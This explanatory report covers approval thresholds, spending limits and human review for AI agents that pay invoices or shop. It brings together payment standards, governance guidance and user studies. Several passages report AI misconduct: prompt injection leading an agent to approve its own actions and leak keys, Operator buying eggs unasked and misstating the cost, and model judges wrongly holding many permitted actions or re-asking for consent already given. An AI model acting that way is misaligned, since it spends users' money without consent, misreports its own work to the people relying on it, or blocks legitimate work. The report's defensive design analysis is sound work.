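# Approval thresholds and transaction limits for AI agents acting alone and for people acting directly

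## What are approval thresholds and transaction limits, and which actions count as autonomous?

An approval threshold is the amount of money, or the level of risk, above which a person must approve an action. A transaction limit is the most money that can move at all, in one payment or over a period. Companies have long set both for their employees. For example, a clerk may order stationery, but a new lorry needs a director's signature. Companies now need them for AI agents too. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses actions and carries them out through other systems, such as a mailbox, an accounting program or a bank.

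AI agents already do parts of accounts payable, the work of checking and paying suppliers' bills, and some can do more than others without a person. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes one that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, matches each to a known supplier, suggests how to book every line and produces a draft. It handles up to 100 emails a day and never posts an invoice without a person's approval. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, has a system that also pays eligible invoices. With no manual step, it creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters it in the supplier's payment portal on the due date and then matches the transaction to the bill. Ramp announced its accounts-payable agents in October 2025 (Bramwell, 2025, *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*). According to Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, some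 companies now run parts of this work end to end with minimal human intervention.

An imaginary wholesaler receives about 1,000 supplier invoices a month, or roughly 50 each working day. Most are for a few hundred dollars, and a handful exceed $10,000. Its agent reads the invoices, checks them against orders and can prepare payments at the bank. If the company allows it, the agent can also send them. Sending is the commit point, the step at which an action takes effect outside the system. Until then, the payment is a draft. It is complete in every detail but has no effect until someone with authority finalises it, and anyone can still correct or discard it.

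### Three ways to pay one invoice

Suppose a packaging supplier bills the wholesaler for $640. A clerk can log in to the bank, type the account number and the amount, and send the money. Or the agent can fill in the payment, and the clerk can check the payee, account and amount and then send it. Or, if the finance manager told the agent last month that it may pay small invoices from known suppliers, the agent can match the invoice to its order and pay it without anyone checking the payment.

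An action is interactive if a person performs it, or confirms it in its final form just before it takes effect. A payment is therefore interactive when the clerk makes it directly or confirms the agent's draft. When the agent pays under the manager's standing permission, the payment is autonomous, because no person confirmed that particular payment. This classification doesn't depend on how much of the work the agent did. Even if the agent reads the invoice, finds the order, catches a pricing error and fills in every field, the payment is interactive if the clerk confirms the result.

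The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for AP2, an open payment standard that Google announced in September 2025, makes the same distinction. In its "human present" mode, also called direct, the user sees and approves the final basket and payment. In its "human not present" mode, also called autonomous, the user approves a set of constraints. The agent later signs a final payment with its own key and attaches those constraints, so that the shop and the payment companies can check the payment against them.

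The distinction applies to single actions, and a deployment will often mix autonomous actions with ones a person approves. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person only observing, with audits afterwards. At one level in between, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. An invoice agent at that level pays $640 autonomously but drafts a $6,400 payment for the clerk to confirm.

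### Why a chat does not make later actions interactive

A manager who types "pay the packaging supplier whenever the invoice matches an order" isn't there when the agent makes the payment, and the invoice may not even exist when the manager gives the instruction. People who have just spent ten minutes instructing an agent tend to feel that they are supervising it, even if it will act later without them.

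AP2's autonomous mode includes purchases whose conditions the user has formally approved in advance. For example, a user asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must repeat back what it has understood, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check, approves the conditions and leaves the session. Days later the agent finds the shoes and pays. The purchase is autonomous because the user approved only the conditions and never saw the basket. A shop that is unsure it has understood the order can call the user back to approve the final version, which makes the purchase interactive.

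An agent can send a different payment from the one a person approved in the chat. If it writes that it is about to pay $640 to the packaging supplier and the manager replies "yes", it could still send another amount or use another account number. This could happen by mistake or through prompt injection, where someone plants text in a document, such as an invoice, and the model follows it as an instruction. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It therefore requires a "trusted surface" for approvals, which is a screen that runs on deterministic code with no language model, shows the actual contents of the payment and collects the person's consent. A "yes" in a chat window makes a payment interactive only if something comparable ties it to the payment that goes out.

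Remembered approvals also make it harder to tell which actions are autonomous. In CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA presents as a case study, a user's approval of a file edit lasts for the session, and approval of a command can last permanently for a project. The first run of the command is interactive and every later run is autonomous. An "always allow" button beside a supplier's name would make later payments to that supplier autonomous in the same way. In another IMDA case, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, signs a fresh authorisation before each monthly payroll, capping the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The agent then calculates the pay and disburses it. The transfer is still autonomous because the director approves only the ceiling.

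Ramp's scheduled card payments are a borderline case of autonomous action. Ramp creates bills automatically but does not bypass the customer's approvers, so an approver may well have seen the supplier and the exact amount. If the card payment follows four weeks later, though, the supplier may have issued a credit note in the meantime. On a strict reading, such a payment is autonomous, with permission limited to one payee, one amount and one date.

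### The controls, set on the invoice agent

The wholesaler's finance manager writes a mandate for the agent, which is a recorded permission stating what it may pay, to whom and within what limits. The figures below are illustrative round numbers. Setting real ones requires knowing the error rates, possible losses and cost of review.

| Control | Setting for the invoice agent | Stops | Lets through |
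|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | Above $1,000, a person must approve the draft | A $4,700 payment that nobody has looked at | Any wrong payment of $1,000 or less |
| Hard limit per transaction | The payment system rejects anything above $10,000 from the agent, even with approval | A $480 invoice misread as $48,000, even if the clerk clicks "approve" | The same invoice misread as $4,800, if the clerk misses it |
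| Cumulative limit | Autonomous payments total at most $15,000 a day; the rest wait as drafts | A long run of small wrong payments | A steady loss that stays under the cap each day |
| Limit on actions per hour | At most 10 autonomous payments an hour | A fault that sends the same payment over and over | The first ten |
| Permitted payees | Only suppliers and bank accounts that a person has entered | An invented supplier; a real supplier's invoice with a fraudster's account number | A duplicate or inflated bill from a listed supplier |
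| Expiry date | The mandate ends after 90 days | Payments under a permission that everyone has forgotten | Any error before that date |

A payment above the approval threshold goes to a person, who can approve or reject it. The agent cannot make a payment above the hard limit, no matter who has approved it, so the finance manager has to make it under a personal login. These two settings divide the wholesaler's invoices by size among the three ways of paying. The agent pays invoices up to $1,000 alone and drafts payments from there to $10,000 for a person to confirm, while a person pays larger invoices directly.

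*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that applies such rules in three stages. Rules that forbid an action come first and override all others, rules that allow low-risk actions come second, and whatever remains goes to a person. The $640 invoice passes the first stage because it is under the hard limit, the supplier's account is on the list and the mandate has not expired. It passes the second because it is under the threshold and within the hourly and daily limits. A $4,700 invoice from the same supplier reaches the third stage and goes to the clerk.

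Huang and Zhou add a separate layer of rate limits and budget caps for actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". Suppose a fraudster has taken over a listed supplier's billing and sends twenty false invoices of $950 each, all under the approval threshold. On a day with no other payments, the agent pays ten in the first hour and five in the second. The sixteenth would take the day's total to $15,200, which is over the daily cap, so it waits for a person. The wholesaler still loses $14,250 of the $19,000. A more patient fraudster who splits a false $4,800 bill into five of $960 stays within every limit in the table, and only the match against orders, or an extra cap on the weekly total per supplier, would catch it.

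The hourly limit slows the losses when something fails quickly. If a fault makes the agent resend a $300 payment in a loop, the daily limit alone permits fifty copies, or $15,000, perhaps within a minute. The hourly limit holds the loss to $3,000 in the first hour, but the extra time helps only if someone checks the payments. The daily limit also depends on someone checking, because it resets every morning. Exposure, the most that the company could lose before someone notices an error and stops it, is $15,000 if a person reads the payment log every evening and $105,000 if someone reads it once a week. If nobody reads it, the mandate permits up to $1.35 million in payments before it expires.

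AP2 offers most of these controls as ready-made constraints: a range for the amount of a single payment, a list of allowed payees, a total budget, a frequency with a maximum number of payments, a window of execution dates and an expiry time. The shortest fixed interval for the frequency is a day, so a company that wants an hourly limit has to enforce it elsewhere. To enforce the total budget, whoever checks a payment must add it to the sum of all earlier payments under the same mandate. For the expiry time, AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and its sample mandate for buying a pair of trainers lasts one hour. An invoice agent's task never finishes, so the wholesaler has to pick an expiry date and renew the mandate.

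IMDA advises organisations to enforce limits and approvals in the surrounding system rather than rely on the agent's instructions, since the agent may "forget" an instruction or an attacker may persuade it to ignore one. Terminal 3 runs its check in secure hardware, which blocks and logs any action outside the signed authorisation.

### Approval before, review after, monitoring during

Human oversight covers several activities that the standard terms barely distinguish. The abstract of ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* equates oversight with human control and monitoring. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. People commonly use "in the loop" for approving individual actions, "on the loop" for watching a system and stepping in, and "in command" for deciding whether to use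 it at all. For payments, the useful distinction is when a person reviews the transaction.

Approval before the action means that the software stops at the commit point until someone approves. Cloudflare's developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, gives code for a program that checks an expense claim, pauses for up to seven days and pays only after approval. Other examples send a reminder after four hours, pass the request to a manager after 24, or require several approvers and reject a second vote from the same person. Cloudflare advises showing the approver what the action will do, including every argument, which is the "final form" that makes an action interactive. If nobody answers, the request should escalate or fail, and IMDA likewise recommends denial by default when supervisors can't be reached. If the clerk is ill, the wholesaler's $4,700 invoice is therefore delayed until someone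 has reviewed it.

In a sampled review, the agent acts first and a person checks some of the results later. IMDA's example is Dayos, a software company whose agent resolves about 60% of internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. Dayos accepts the delay because it can reverse every action in that group. Sampling suits bank transfers less well, because the money may have been gone for up to two weeks by the time of the review, and a reviewer who samples 5% of payments can expect to see only one wrong payment in twenty. For the invoice agent, sampling mainly measures how often the agent makes mistakes.

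Monitoring with the power to stop falls in between. A person watches the agent's actions as they happen, or is alerted by software that does, and can halt them. Users of Microsoft's agent can stop a task partway, and administrators can switch the agent off for a whole company. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool, but warns that agents may act too fast for anyone to intervene before harm occurs. Monitoring therefore depends on the hourly limit, because a manager alerted at the tenth payment can prevent further payments but cannot recall those already made.

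An autonomous payment becomes interactive only if a person approves it beforehand. Forms of human oversight can be combined, and FSI-AgentGov's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Trigger Definitions* (2026) gives a typical example. It is one person's open project for financial firms, not a regulator's rule. Its agents for routine actions proceed alone up to $1,000 and hand over to a person above that amount or when their confidence score falls below 0.85. Every completed action is also reviewed.

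The wholesaler has to decide which of its agent's payments a person must approve, and how much money the agent may move without approval, both in a single payment and in total.

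## Why let an agent draft an action but not finalise it?

A draft is easy to discard, but a payment can be hard to reverse. If the wholesaler's agent drafts a second payment for an invoice that the company has already settled, the clerk deletes the draft. If the agent sends the payment, someone has to ask the supplier for a refund, and if the money went to a fraudster, the company may not be able to get it back. Later steps can make the mistake worse. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent builds each step on the one before, so an early irreversible action limits what anyone can still correct. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier may also mark the invoice as settled, then reject the right supplier's reminder as a duplicate.

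Many instructions are also ambiguous until there is a concrete action on the screen. A click on a button that reads "Pay $640" leaves little to interpret. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online logins, South contrasts such clicks with the way people instruct agents. People forward a long email thread, or upload a scanned invoice with a spoken comment, and the agent has to work out what they want and what they have permitted. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a manager who says "give Sarah a bonus". The company may employ two Sarahs, and the manager hasn't given an amount or a reason. An agent that fills these gaps makes several decisions for the manager, and a draft with a full name and an amount lets the manager see them before the bonus is paid.

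Finalising an action can also bind the principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts. A tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. If the wholesaler's agent emails a supplier to accept a price rise, the supplier may well rely on it, whereas an unsent draft commits nobody. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual design for an operating system for agents, lets low-risk, reversible actions run automatically but requires an identifiable person to authorise contracts and transfers of funds. The system records who confirmed the action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied.

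Accountants have long required one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it, a rule called segregation of duties. Fraud then takes two dishonest people, and both employees have a chance to catch a mistake. An agent can easily take the preparer's role, but whether the rule still holds depends on who approves. If a clerk tells the agent to pay a friend's company and then approves the draft, the clerk has done both jobs. For larger payments, the approver should therefore be someone other than the person who gave the instruction.

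The agent must not be able to reach the approve button either. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. When the researchers switched off its safeguards and planted instructions on a web page, the agent logged in to its own control page and approved its own actions.

### From draft to payment, step by step

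The $4,700 invoice from the packaging supplier is above the wholesaler's approval threshold, so the agent can only draft the payment. A sound sequence from there looks like this:

1. The agent prepares the payment. It fills in the payee, account number, amount, date and invoice number, and attaches the invoice, the order and the delivery note. Its login at the bank doesn't allow it to send anything of this size.
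2. The payment system freezes the draft. It saves those fields as version 1 and calculates a hash from them, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit.
3. The reviewer sees the exact payment next to its evidence. The screen takes the amount and account number from the frozen draft, not from the agent's description of it, and highlights anything unusual, such as an account number that differs from last month's.
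4. The reviewer approves version 1 and nothing else. The system records the reviewer's name, the time and the hash. Just before sending, it calculates the hash again and refuses to pay if the two differ.
5. The approval works once and then expires, for example at the end of the next working day.
6. If anyone, including the agent, changes the payee, the account or the amount, the result is version 2, which needs a new approval.

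Payment companies already build the freezing step into some products. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, issues tokens that let an application such as ChatGPT start a payment without seeing the buyer's card details. Each token is valid only for one merchant and one cart total. An agent with a token for a $90 pair of shoes can't use it at another shop or to buy two pairs.

The evidence in step 3 is easy to get wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the request to name the specific action and its key details, because people click through a vague "are you sure?". But if the agent writes the request, those details can be wrong. It is safest to take the amount from the system that will charge it and the account number from the supplier record that a person entered earlier. The agent can still explain, for example, why the invoice is $200 above the order, as long as the reviewer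 can see that this is an explanation and not a record.

Expiry protects against changes outside the draft. The hash shows that the drafted payment hasn't changed since Monday, but by Thursday a colleague may have paid the bill by hand.

Requiring new approval after every change can annoy people. Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use their agent in hour-long sessions. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves, and four wanted a third option besides approving and rejecting. Letting the reviewer correct the draft on screen would address both complaints, since confirming the corrected version would count as the new approval. But if the reviewer enters a new account number, a second person should confirm it, because otherwise the same person would both prepare and approve the most dangerous field on the form.

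The sequence can also fail after approval. If the bank's connection drops while the payment is going out, the agent can't tell whether it went through, and trying again may pay twice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the agent make one limited check, here by looking at the bank's list of recent payments, and hand over to a person if the answer is still unclear.

### Approval when the user is away

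An agent may finish its draft hours after the user has closed the laptop. South recommends using an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), to get approval in such cases. Say the agent completes the $4,700 draft at seven in the evening, when the finance manager is on a train. The agent's software sends a request to the company's authorisation server, the service that checks identities and grants permissions. The server sends a notification to the manager's phone. The manager unlocks the phone, reads the request and approves or rejects it, and the server passes the decision back to the agent's software. The "backchannel" is the direct connection between that software and the server, which works even if the manager has no browser open.

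The agent can carry on with other invoices while it waits for a decision. In poll mode, it checks the server at intervals, which suits overnight batches. In ping mode, the server notifies it that a decision is ready, and in push mode, the server sends the full result at once.

The request can include a "binding message", which tells the user what they are approving. A manager who reads the request several hours later could check "Pay $4,700 to the packaging supplier, account ending 3381", but would learn very little from "Approve request from invoice agent?" South values these messages because they let the agent supply context. But the agent could describe one payment and prepare another, as it could when asking for a "yes" in a chat. The company's own software should therefore write the message from the frozen draft, and the bank should accept the resulting permission for that payment only.

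For approvals that need more than a notification, South also describes an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The tool's server sends the user to a trusted web page to enter card details or consent to a payment, so nothing sensitive passes through the agent's software.

### Choosing the commit points: a fixed list or a model's judgement

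A fixed list can specify which types of action require approval, so that sending a payment always does and reading an invoice never does. The rules are the same every time, and text hidden in an invoice cannot change them. This works well when each type of action has its own function, as when the wholesaler's agent can pay only by calling the bank's payment function. It works badly for an agent that operates a web browser, because nearly every action is a click, and a list based on type cannot separate a click that opens a menu from one that buys a lorry.

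The other way is to have an AI model judge each proposed action. A model can tell the two clicks apart by reading the page, but it can also misread the page, and whoever wrote the page can try to mislead it.

Magentic-UI's "action guard" combines fixed labels with a language model's judgment. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled "always", so the agent must ask the user first. Scrolling is labelled "never", so the agent can go ahead without asking. The language model decides whether the user must approve only when an action is labelled "maybe", such as clicking a button.

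Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the whole system, including requests to read private security keys, fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. None worked in the default configuration. With the protections off, the fake updates and similar tricks still failed, but planted instructions got the agent to give away private keys. This is good evidence for having protections, but weaker evidence for the guard in particular, because the default configuration also isolates the agent from the user's files and gives it a browser with no saved logins. Some attacks would therefore have failed even if the guard had missed them.

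Of the 12 users, six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four specifically wanted approval for high-risk actions such as payments. The group was small and the task was ordering pizza, but these views fit the logic of the commit point, since a full cart is only a draft.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that classifying an action as high-impact is a product, legal or operational decision, so the organisation should attach the rule to each tool rather than let a model guess from the wording of a request. They tested this with seven models acting as agents in 144 simulated tasks involving staff records, bonuses, databases and servers. The agent should have stopped in 120 of the tasks, where something such as an amount or an authorisation was missing, and gone ahead in the other 24, where the user had supplied everything.

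Each model worked under three conditions: with no policy, with written instructions to pause before risky actions, and with checkpoints in the software that carries out the agent's actions. The checkpoints tested whether every required field was present, whether the agent could confirm the current state of the system, and whether the user had explicitly authorised the action. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged authorisation from the conversation, without seeing the agent's reasoning. This design therefore still relied on a model's judgement, but only about whether the user had given permission, not about whether the action needed permission.

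The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous tasks stopped, and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
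| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of 24 authorised tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. With checkpoints, it completed 22. Across all seven models, checkpoints stopped between 87.5% and about 91% of hazardous tasks and allowed between 75% and 92% of authorised ones. However, they reduced the number of authorised tasks Llama completed from 22 to 18.

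The remaining tenth or so of hazardous tasks did not all end in harm. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suspect the ceiling comes from cases where the agent declined by itself and never called the tool, so no checkpoint fired. With 24 authorised tasks, each one moves the result by about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The difference between one task and 22 is large enough to matter, and it is the best reason here to put the stop in the software rather than in the prompt.

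Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, test the second approach on its own, with a model deciding whether each action may go ahead. They wrote 106 short descriptions of an agent about to act at work, many based on public incidents, and gave each model the request, the proposed action and the evidence. The correct answer was to proceed in 56 cases and to hold in 50. They ran each of 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting five times per case and took the majority answer.

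The models wrongly allowed 1.0% of the actions they should have held and wrongly held 28.1% of those they should have allowed. In one case based on a well-known incident, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations held the action. In the reversed version, an agent has one notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the recipient's records and due process. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations held that too. Across all such pairs, accuracy was 98.5% on the well-known incidents and 63.8% on the reversed versions.

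The gap between incidents and reversals is weak support for the idea that the models recognise famous scandals and ignore the evidence, because it depends heavily on who decides the correct answers. Serdar and Mertayak set the answers themselves. Three other people judged the same cases, and their majority agreed with the key 87.7% of the time. When the models are scored against that majority, the gap shrinks from about 35 points to about four. The overall lean towards holding grows, to 41.1% wrongly held and 0.36% wrongly allowed. That lean may be partly due to the choice of cases, since nobody checked that the two groups were equally difficult. The models only read about the actions and didn't carry any out, and the list of models closed on June 8, 2026. Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, got the best average score with its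 reasoning at the minimum.

A judge that behaved this way at the wholesaler would rarely let a bad payment through, but it would send the clerk many good ones. Serdar and Mertayak chose difficult cases, so 28% is not a forecast for ordinary invoices. Still, combining a fixed list with a model seems better for payments. The list stops every payment above $1,000, and the model can stop smaller ones that look odd but can't release any that the list has stopped. For browser agents, which need the model's judgement, the payment itself should require a separate check that doesn't depend on recognising the right button.

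### What shopping agents do before they pay

Without that separate check, an agent can spend money its user hasn't approved. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early consumer browser agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. He had logged it in to grocery services that had a credit card on file. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) recounts that Operator bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $31.43 without asking, and that Fowler learned of it from a credit card alert. Operator then reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen had obscured some of the fees.

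OpenAI's rule at the time required Operator to ask for approval before submitting an order. The company confirmed that the agent had made a mistake, and said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The rule evidently depended on the model to follow it. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, still relied on training when it came out in July 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had trained it to ask permission before online purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking.

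Newer products build the approval into the payment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, at first for some US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents pay without access to the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* reports that the user sees the merchant, items, total and selected card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Each approval leaves a record of what the user permitted. Meta's agent Muse asks for a similar scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

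An agent that fails to ask therefore can't pay from the wallet, but it might still be able to pay in other ways. The egg purchase went through on a card that Instacart already held, and a wallet has no control over cards saved with shops.

Other companies also start with a person approving each purchase. When Visa connected its network to ChatGPT in June 2026, it promised spending limits, approved merchants and required approval steps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026). Visa expects that most agents will at first send the customer a notification to approve the purchase, Fortune (2026) reports. In October 2026 Walmart announced separate profiles for customers' agents. The customer approves every purchase by default but can let the agent spend alone up to a limit, as the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają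 agentom AI płacić za zakupy* explains. Only 31% of respondents to a survey by Okta, a login software company, would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked, according to the same article.

Few of these companies treat approval of every transaction as a permanent requirement. OpenAI plans to let users set rules by amount, product category and period, and agents could buy routine items more freely within those rules. Because those purchases would be autonomous, the wallet would need the same kinds of limits as the wholesaler's invoice agent.

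### Does checking a draft save any work?

Whether an agent's drafts save a clerk time depends on how long it takes to check a draft compared with doing the task, and on how many drafts the clerk has to throw away. If an agent drafts invoice payments, the clerk checks them instead of preparing them, which the clerk may find duller and no faster.

Let *d* be the time needed to do the task, *c* the time needed to check a draft, and *r* the share of drafts that the clerk rejects and then does from scratch. With drafts, the average time per task is *c* + *rd*. Drafts save time when this is less than *d*, which means *c* < (1 − *r*)*d*. Suppose entering a payment by hand takes six minutes, checking a draft takes a minute and a half, and the clerk rejects one draft in twenty. The average is then 1.8 minutes, a saving of 70%. Even an agent that had half its drafts rejected would save time, because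 the break-even rejection rate is 75%. But if checking takes five and a half minutes, drafts stop saving time once the clerk rejects more than about 8% of them.

The time it takes to check a draft matters, and it depends on whether the reviewer has something to compare the draft with. An invoice is quick to check because the order gives the price, the delivery note gives the quantity and the supplier record gives the account number. An order drafted from the request "Find the cheapest packaging supplier and order 500 boxes" takes much longer. Every field may be correct, but the reviewer can't tell whether the agent missed a cheaper supplier without repeating the search. One of the Magentic-UI users raised this problem about filtering long lists of options. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust it anyway.

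That second user also shows that the formula counts the reviewer's time but ignores the errors the reviewer misses, so a careless check always looks efficient. A realistic estimate of *c* has to be the time needed for a check that would catch a wrong account number.

A company can speed up some slow checks by doing the longest part in advance. For example, a buyer can compare packaging suppliers once a year and choose one. The reviewer then only has to check each drafted order against the agreed price list.

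An agent can also save a person's time by asking only when it is stuck. Mozannar and colleagues tested their agent on 162 research questions with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain came from the simulated user doing the work. Unlike a person, it was also always available and attentive. The experiment tested help with questions, not approval of payments, but it suggests that a small amount of attention at the right moment can improve an agent's results considerably.

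The clerk's objection is weaker for larger payments. A company that follows segregation of duties already has two people handle each one, one to prepare it and one to approve it. The agent takes over the preparation, and a person approves the payment as before.

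## Do people catch errors when they are asked to approve?

People approve many wrong actions, even when the software pauses for them to check. In studies from 2025 and 2026, reviewers noticed between about one in ten and three in four problems, depending on how often errors came up and what the screen showed. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong actions they stop. If the wholesaler's agent drafts 20 wrong payments in a year, five go out if the clerk's catch rate is 75%, and about 17 go out if it is 14%.

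### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The 14% comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve most commands before it ran them. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode an AI model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the decision.

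A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even when the tester approved it.

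Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused.

People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in the session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show it, so part of the drop could come from fast clickers, who reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

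With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was defending a change to it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been ruined, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Approving a coding command also differs from approving a payment, because a long command can be hard to read even for a programmer, whereas the wholesaler's clerk can compare a draft with the order.

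The article also gives no figure for harmless commands blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, makes it unlikely that the check scored well by blocking too much. In 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. However, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

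Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice seems inconsistent with a catch rate of 13.6%. The earlier post explains that auto mode is meant for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off or find them too slow, and that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. The experiment measured how people treat routine prompts. Someone who approves one large change a week, and knows that it matters, may do much better, but the study included nobody in that position.

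### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions. Anthropic accepts that most of these requests are probably safe but thinks that a rate this high suggests many people click without reading. They may well do so, but an approval rate can't establish whether people read the requests.

Suppose the wholesaler's clerk receives 1,000 drafts, of which ten are wrong. A careful clerk might stop all ten and also send back 20 good ones with a question. A careless clerk might send back 30 good drafts at random and let all ten errors through. Both clerks approve 97% of the drafts, but the careful clerk's catch rate is 100% and the careless clerk's is zero.

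If the company knows how many drafts are wrong, it can use the approval rate to work out the maximum catch rate. If 100 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, a 97% approval rate would be alarming, because the 30 rejections could stop at most 30 of the wrong ones.

The same users reject 39% of plans, the outlines of steps that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. The rejection rate is much weaker evidence that they find errors in plans, because rejecting a plan is also a way to ask for a different approach, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

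Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop paying attention to them or turn them off. Among Claude Code's users, 62% have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The Decoder reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely participants watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, and their time and energy.

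*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the software to approve everything. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

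These figures agree with the experiment but can't confirm it, because nobody assigned sessions to modes at random. People who work on live databases may prefer manual approval, and their accidents would be more serious in either mode. The percentages are also shares of only the flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm falls without anyone being safer.

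### Reviewers outside Anthropic's study

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested requests closer to ordinary spending. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants who decided on every action separately still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. About a third let the agent add travel insurance for $12, and about a third let it buy an airport lounge pass for $25. The money was imaginary, and some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, so these approvals aren't errors in the way that paying a forged invoice is.

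The catch rate of about 60% may be so much higher than 13.6% partly because more than a third of Yan's actions were unrequested. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The share of dangerous commands is similarly high, at about 34%, and the game warns players about threats, but the average player still missed one dangerous command in three. People who expect errors look for them, so tests with many errors probably overstate how well reviewers catch them in ordinary work. The clerk may see one wrong draft in a hundred, which is closer to the single bad command in Anthropic's study. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap in catch rates comes from how common the errors were.

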